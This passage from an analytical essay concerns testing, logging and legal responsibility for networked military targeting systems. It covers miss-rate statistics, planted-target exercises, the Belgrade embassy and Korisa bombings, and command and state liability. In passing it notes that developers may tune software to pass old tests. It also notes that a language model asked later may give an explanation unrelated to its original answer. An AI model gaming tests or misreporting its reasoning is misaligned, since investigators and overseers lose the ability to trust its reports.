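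If testers feed the system 300 unlawful targets and it stops them all, the true miss rate may still be above zero. At a miss rate of 1 per cent, the chance of stopping all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the system misses fewer than 1 in 100. When a test produces no misses, the 95 per cent upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases. A single miss among the 300 would raise the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

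If a headquarters receives 20 unlawful nominations a day, a 1 per cent miss rate means it approves one unlawful strike every five days on average, and a 0.1 per cent miss rate means one every 50 days.

These figures assume that the test cases are independent and resemble the ones staff will meet in war. Testing the same marked hospital 300 times would show little more than testing it once. The figures are also averages over the chains the testers used. If one of the 4,800 chains stops nothing, and the testers spread 300 cases over the chains at random, there is a 94 per cent chance that no case goes through the broken one.

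Giving each chain its own 300 cases would take 1.44 million tests. At one minute each, that is more than two and a half years of testing day and night. Testers could look for bad connections with far fewer chains by selecting 240 that together include every possible pair of components. Testing those would reveal, for example, that one sensor reports height in feet to a weapon that uses metres. It could miss a fault that appears only when three particular components work together, and it would provide little information about rare errors.

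A force could reasonably test the 240 chains first, then use most of its remaining cases on the chains that will handle the most strikes. It could restrict untested combinations to places with few civilians. Each result applies only to the versions tested, so the force would need to test again after a new model or a large database import. Some of the cases should be new each time, because developers may have tuned the software to pass the old ones.

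### Exercises with planted targets

The best test cases are realistic mistakes hidden among ordinary work. Testers could run a copy of the network disconnected from live weapons, staff it with the people who would use it in war, and plant unlawful targets without telling the staff which they are.

| Planted case | Where it should stop | Likely fault if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A school listed as a barracks, with a new image of children in the yard | Nomination tool or target validation | Reviewers trust the label and do not study the image |
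| An aim point that somebody moved 300 metres after approval | Release of the weapon | Nobody compares the two sets of coordinates |
| A strike that headquarters cancelled one minute ago | Weapon or crew | The cancellation arrives late or does not block the attack |
| A lawful depot beside a road that evacuees are about to use | Whole-operation review | The review has no access to planned civilian movements |

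The exercise needs lawful targets too, because a system that stopped everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Testers should also record which check stopped each case. If the last check caught 290 of 300 planted unlawful targets, the force has a good final check and several earlier ones that hardly work. The pace has to be realistic, because a team that catches every planted school at ten targets an hour may miss half of them at a hundred.

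People in an exercise are probably more alert than they would be in the third week of a war. Airport security deals with a similar problem by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. An armed force should be much more reluctant to plant false targets in a live system, where failing to remove one properly could kill people.

### Logs that show which check saw what

Testers and investigators can locate a fault only if each component logs every check it makes, including those that find nothing. Each entry should give the time, the software and database versions, the facts on the screen, the result and the name of anyone who overrode it. All components need to use the same number for each target and have synchronised clocks. Otherwise an investigator may be unable to tell whether a warning arrived before or after the weapon's release.

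A log should record separately whether a message was sent, received and opened. At Kunduz, headquarters emailed material showing the hospital to the aircraft, but the crew never received it. The log should also give the original source of each fact, so that three confirmations from one database do not look like three independent checks. For a language model, the force needs to keep the exact request, the documents supplied and the answer, because if an investigator asks the model months later why it recommended a building as a target, it may produce a plausible explanation unrelated to the original answer.

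Each log entry can include a code computed from the entry before it, which discourages tampering by making later changes detectable. Somebody outside the unit should hold a copy. A weapon has to transmit its log before impact, because the explosion will destroy the original. A complete log can show that an officer kept a file open for 20 seconds, but not what they thought about it.

Without such records, investigators may have to rely on what the attacker chooses to tell them. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft dropped ten bombs at the village of Korisa and killed as many as 87 civilians, mainly refugees. NATO said that intelligence had identified a military camp there, that a pilot had seen the silhouettes of vehicles, and that it believed the area was clear of civilians. A committee reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former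 Yugoslavia. It found the information about Korisa conflicting and insufficient to show a crime. The committee had worked mainly from public documents and had not interviewed anyone who directed or flew the missions. NATO had given only a general reply when the prosecutor's office asked about specific incidents.

### Who owes the duty of precaution

Article 57's main duties fall on those who plan or decide upon an attack, which under the UK manual's test means anyone with any discretion over how to carry it out. People who merely follow orders, with no discretion, must still call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. The US Law of War Manual, revised in 2023, uses similarly broad wording. It refers to "persons who plan, authorize, or make other decisions" in conducting attacks, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*.

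In the fuel depot attack, the commander and the planner who chose the weapon clearly had discretion. A crew able to steer the weapon away would also have had some. The drone operator who reported six trucks had almost none over the attack, and the civilian affairs cell had no part in it.

The test fits less well when someone without authority supplies the decisive fact. An analyst who labels a building a naval facility does not decide to attack it, but everyone who does decide may rely on the label. An engineer who sets a tool's certainty threshold at 80 per cent may influence hundreds of strikes without hearing of any of them. Such people arguably help to plan attacks, but the argument weakens the further their work is from a particular strike.

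### The embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency. China found the explanation unconvincing.

The ICTY committee's report sets out the American account. Targeting staff had a street address for the agency, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, and tried to find it on three maps. None of the maps marked the agency or showed the embassy's current location correctly. An intelligence officer then estimated the agency's position with land navigation techniques and mistook the embassy for the agency. These techniques can locate a distant object roughly but are not accurate enough for choosing where to drop a bomb.

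Several later reviews all missed the error. Reviewers, including some at the Joint Staff, compared the coordinates on the target sheet with information a mapping analyst had put into a database. The committee called this a circular process. None of the databases had the embassy in the right place, and nobody consulted a person who might have known the building. Late in the process, another intelligence officer suspected the mistake and tried to raise it, but the concern never reached the senior managers who might have stopped the strike.

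The United States apologised and agreed to pay China $28 million, plus $4.5 million for the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers. The committee thought the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target. It also thought that holding senior leaders criminally responsible would be inappropriate, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. It recommended that the prosecutor not investigate.

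The conclusion about the aircrew is persuasive, since a bomber crew at night had no realistic way to discover that the address was wrong. The reasoning about senior leaders is harder to accept in a kill web, where most of what a commander knows comes from another organisation, because applied broadly it would excuse almost everyone at the top. A narrower reading would excuse only leaders who had no reason to doubt the information. The warning about the embassy did not reach the people in charge, but commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old data before the Minab strike. Whether anyone committed a crime there is a separate question, and the Pentagon has not yet published its investigation.

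### Guilt, command and the state

A person is guilty of a war crime only if they had a guilty state of mind. Under Additional Protocol I, wilfully attacking civilians is a grave breach. In *Galić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not negligence. An attack can therefore break the law without anyone being a war criminal. After the strike on a hospital in Kunduz, US Central Command disciplined 16 people. It said that some had violated the law of armed conflict, but that the strike was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

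Broadly, command responsibility makes a superior answerable for crimes by subordinates if the superior knew, or had reason to know, that the subordinates were committing them or about to, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does little to help after an honest mistake, because there is no underlying crime. It also applies poorly to people outside the commander's control, such as the other agency's officials in the Belgrade case. Software cannot be a guilty subordinate, so a commander who carelessly relies on a bad tool has to be judged on their own conduct.

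A state can be responsible for a wrongful strike even if no individual is found guilty. It answers for what its armed forces and agencies do, so it cannot escape responsibility by showing that the air force relied on the intelligence service. Under Additional Protocol I, it may have to pay compensation for violations. Somebody still has to establish a breach, and an honest error may not be a breach if the attacker took every feasible precaution. There may also be no court with jurisdiction over the claim.

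In the fuel depot case, a prosecutor would probably find nobody to charge. Commanders would not be liable under command responsibility, because no subordinate committed a crime. The best claim would be against the state, because its forces together held all the facts and it had built a network in which the planners could not find one of those facts. It is uncertain whether a court would combine what separate units knew and treat it as the state's knowledge.

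### One person who answers for the whole

A force could name an officer who answers for the legality of the whole operation. The main benefit would come before the strike. The intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target would have had someone to call who had the power to stop the bomber. The named officer would also have a reason to ask who had not been consulted, which is nobody's job when responsibility is spread across many people.

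Appointing an officer does not make them guilty of whatever goes wrong. If the officer honestly and reasonably believed the embassy was an arms agency, criminal law would treat them much as the committee treated the senior leaders. The appointment could still help justify disciplining the officer for carelessness, and it would make ignorance harder to excuse because the officer's job would include finding out.

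The main objection is that the force would be appointing a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The ICTY committee considered inadequate databases, and the assumption that they were accurate, central to the embassy bombing, and dismissing one officer could not fix those databases.

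Workload strengthens the objection. The 2026 war averaged about 425 targets a day, so one officer reviewing them all in a 12-hour shift would have about 102 seconds for each. Investigators would mostly learn whom to blame from a signature given that quickly.

The appointment is fair only if the officer can see the linked strikes, stop any of them, and limit how many go ahead in a day. They also need staff and the right to appeal to a senior officer outside the operation. If they ask for ten reviewers and get two, the log should record the request and who refused it. An investigator could then hold that person responsible for the shortage, and the named officer responsible only for what two reviewers could reasonably have caught.
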